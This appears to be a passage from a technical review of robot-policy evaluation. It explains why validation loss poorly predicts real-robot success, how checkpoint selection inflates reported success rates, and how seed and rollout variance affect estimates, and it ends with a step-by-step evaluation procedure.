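More recent evidence is less extreme. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) trained policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks with ten seeds each, and tested 12 checkpoints per run with 200 rollouts each. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was the best one in 31 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for a random choice. On average, it fell short of the best checkpoint by 24 per cent of the gap between the run's best and worst. Choosing by the squared error of the predicted actions did worse and never picked the best checkpoint.

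One of their experiments shows that policies with similar average prediction errors can have very different success rates. They disturbed a trained policy either slightly at every step or strongly at the critical moments, such as when the robot aligned a lid with a box. Both disturbances changed the average prediction error by the same amount, about 2.5 per cent, but the first lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the second by 40.

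Diffusion policies have a further problem because their loss measures how well the network removes noise at every noise level, not how good the final action is. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) scored 700 checkpoints. In every run of the diffusion policies and a related type, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to fivefold. Meanwhile, the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell, by up to 29 per cent.

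The action error was a better guide to when training had converged, but among policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, it had no significant correlation with success in 930 real rollouts. Two diffusion policies trained with parameter averaging started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, and their counterparts without it in 2 of 20, although the held-out errors were nearly equal. With only two pairs, the difference may come from variation between training runs. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal a policy's failure to start, because the operator always moved eventually. For one type of policy, the action error predicted success well among the rollouts in which the arm moved.

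Longer histories can also make the loss misleading. In the Square experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that longer contexts lowered both training and validation loss but also lowered success. They suggest that the policies fitted the expert's histories more closely and coped worse with their own. Choosing the context length by validation loss would therefore have tended to select a worse policy.

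### Better scores without rollouts

Kim and colleagues designed a score, also called RACE, to replace the loss. At each step of a held-out successful episode, it compares the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones. The policy gets full marks for a step if these differ no more than recorded actions usually do at similar observations, and a lower mark if they differ more. The score is the running product of these marks, averaged over all steps. A serious early error therefore lowers the product at every later step.

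This score ranked the best checkpoint first in 44 per cent of runs and in the top five in 95 per cent. It also tracked success well in 1,800 rollouts on real robots. These results used settings chosen for each task, and the rankings were less accurate when all tasks shared the same settings.

RACE could easily miss a failure of memory. At the junction, similar observations are paired with both left and right turns, so a wrong turn may be scored as normal variation. Even if the wrong turn scored zero, it is only the last of 50 steps, so the episode would still score 0.98. Comparing similar histories instead of similar observations would fix the first problem, and giving the decisive step more weight would fix the second.

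The best checkpoint also depends on what happens next. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measured how often a policy succeeds at least once in k attempts from the same start:

P_k = average over starts of 1 − (1 − q)^k

where q is the chance of success in one attempt from that start. Suppose one checkpoint has q = 0.5 everywhere, and another always succeeds from 60 per cent of starts and never from the rest. The second is better for a single attempt, at 60 per cent against 50. With eight attempts, the first succeeds from 99.6 per cent of starts and the second still from 60.

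In one set of experiments, the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts peaked earlier in training than the chance of succeeding in a single attempt. Further training also worked better from earlier checkpoints than from final ones with similar single-attempt success, probably because the earlier checkpoints could still sometimes succeed from difficult starting states.

### The bias from reporting the best checkpoint

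Rollouts avoid these problems but introduce a statistical one. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its success rate over n independent rollouts is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a policy with a true success rate of 60 per cent, the standard error of the measured rate is 3.5 percentage points with 200 rollouts and 11 with 20. If 12 of 20 rollouts succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 39 to 78 per cent by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent requires about 350 rollouts of each policy.

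Testing many checkpoints and reporting the best score biases the result upwards. Suppose 13 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60 per cent and each gets 200 rollouts. The highest of 13 independent normal values is on average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 66 per cent. With 20 rollouts each, it will average about 78 per cent. New rollouts of the chosen checkpoint would average 60 per cent.

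For their best-checkpoint results, Agarwal and colleagues evaluated up to 13 checkpoints per simulated run: five with the lowest validation loss, five with the lowest action error and three from near the end of training. *HybridGen* (2025) also reports the best checkpoint's result in simulation, with 50 rollouts per checkpoint, but tests only the last checkpoint on the real robot.

If every method gets the same number of checkpoints and rollouts, much of the bias cancels in a comparison. But the best score still tends to be higher for methods whose checkpoints vary more. Suppose a second method also averages 60 per cent, but its checkpoints' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 13 checkpoints and 200 rollouts each, its best score will be about 78 per cent, compared with 66 for the steady method. Most of this advantage is real, since new rollouts of the winner would give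 about 76 per cent. However, someone who can't test the checkpoints would get 60 per cent on average from either method.

### Seeds, checkpoints and test episodes

A measured success rate varies for three reasons. Suppose an experiment has S training runs with different seeds, tests C checkpoints from each and gives each checkpoint n rollouts. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the overall average is approximately

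σ_seed²/S + σ_checkpoint²/(S·C) + p(1 − p)/(S·C·n)

More rollouts reduce only the last term. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 15 points between seeds and 10 between checkpoints, with p = 0.6. Testing one checkpoint from one run 200 times gives a standard error of 18 points. Testing one checkpoint from each of five runs 40 times gives a standard error of 9 points with the same total number of rollouts, but requires four more training runs.

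When results vary between seeds, more training runs are needed, and each should be reported separately, because a plateau can make some runs succeed and others fail completely. Averaging the parameters within one run does not address variation between runs. In Cowling's tests, four policies of the same type, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their 10 rollouts.

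Fast swings in success between neighbouring checkpoints suggest gradient noise, so averaging or a lower learning rate should help. A slow decline suggests overfitting, and an earlier checkpoint or more varied data is a better remedy. Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task. The policies' predictions at first became more alike, then drifted apart as each policy fitted its own data more closely.

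The more results vary between test episodes, the more rollouts are needed to estimate a policy's success rate. Starting every policy from the same set of positions also makes comparisons more precise, because no policy gets an easier set.

### An evaluation procedure

1. Decide before training how to choose the checkpoints to test, for example the averaged parameters at five evenly spaced points in the second half. Fix the definition of success and the time limit as well.
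2. Use held-out demonstrations to find broken runs and to check whether training has converged. For diffusion policies, measure the error of the actions they produce. In memory tasks, plot the error at the decisive steps separately.
3. Run each candidate from the same set of selection episodes and choose one per training run.
4. Test the chosen checkpoint on new episodes that played no part in the choice. Report the number of successes and an interval from these episodes only.
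5. Repeat the whole procedure with several seeds, including the selection, and report every run.
6. Count failures to start, failures of manipulation and failures of memory separately.

The test episodes for a memory task should include each remembered case equally often. In the junction task, a checkpoint that always turns left and one that always turns right both succeed in half the episodes. Separate results for the two lamp settings would show that neither checkpoint uses the lamp, and that the policy's behaviour reversed between them even though its success rate stayed the same.

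Steps 3 and 4 may be impractical on a real robot. In that case, it is safer to choose one checkpoint in advance, such as the averaged parameters at the end of training, and use every rollout to test it. This may miss a better checkpoint, but the reported success rate will have no selection bias. When comparing two policies, the operator should interleave their rollouts in random order within a session, so that changes in lighting or the robot affect both equally.
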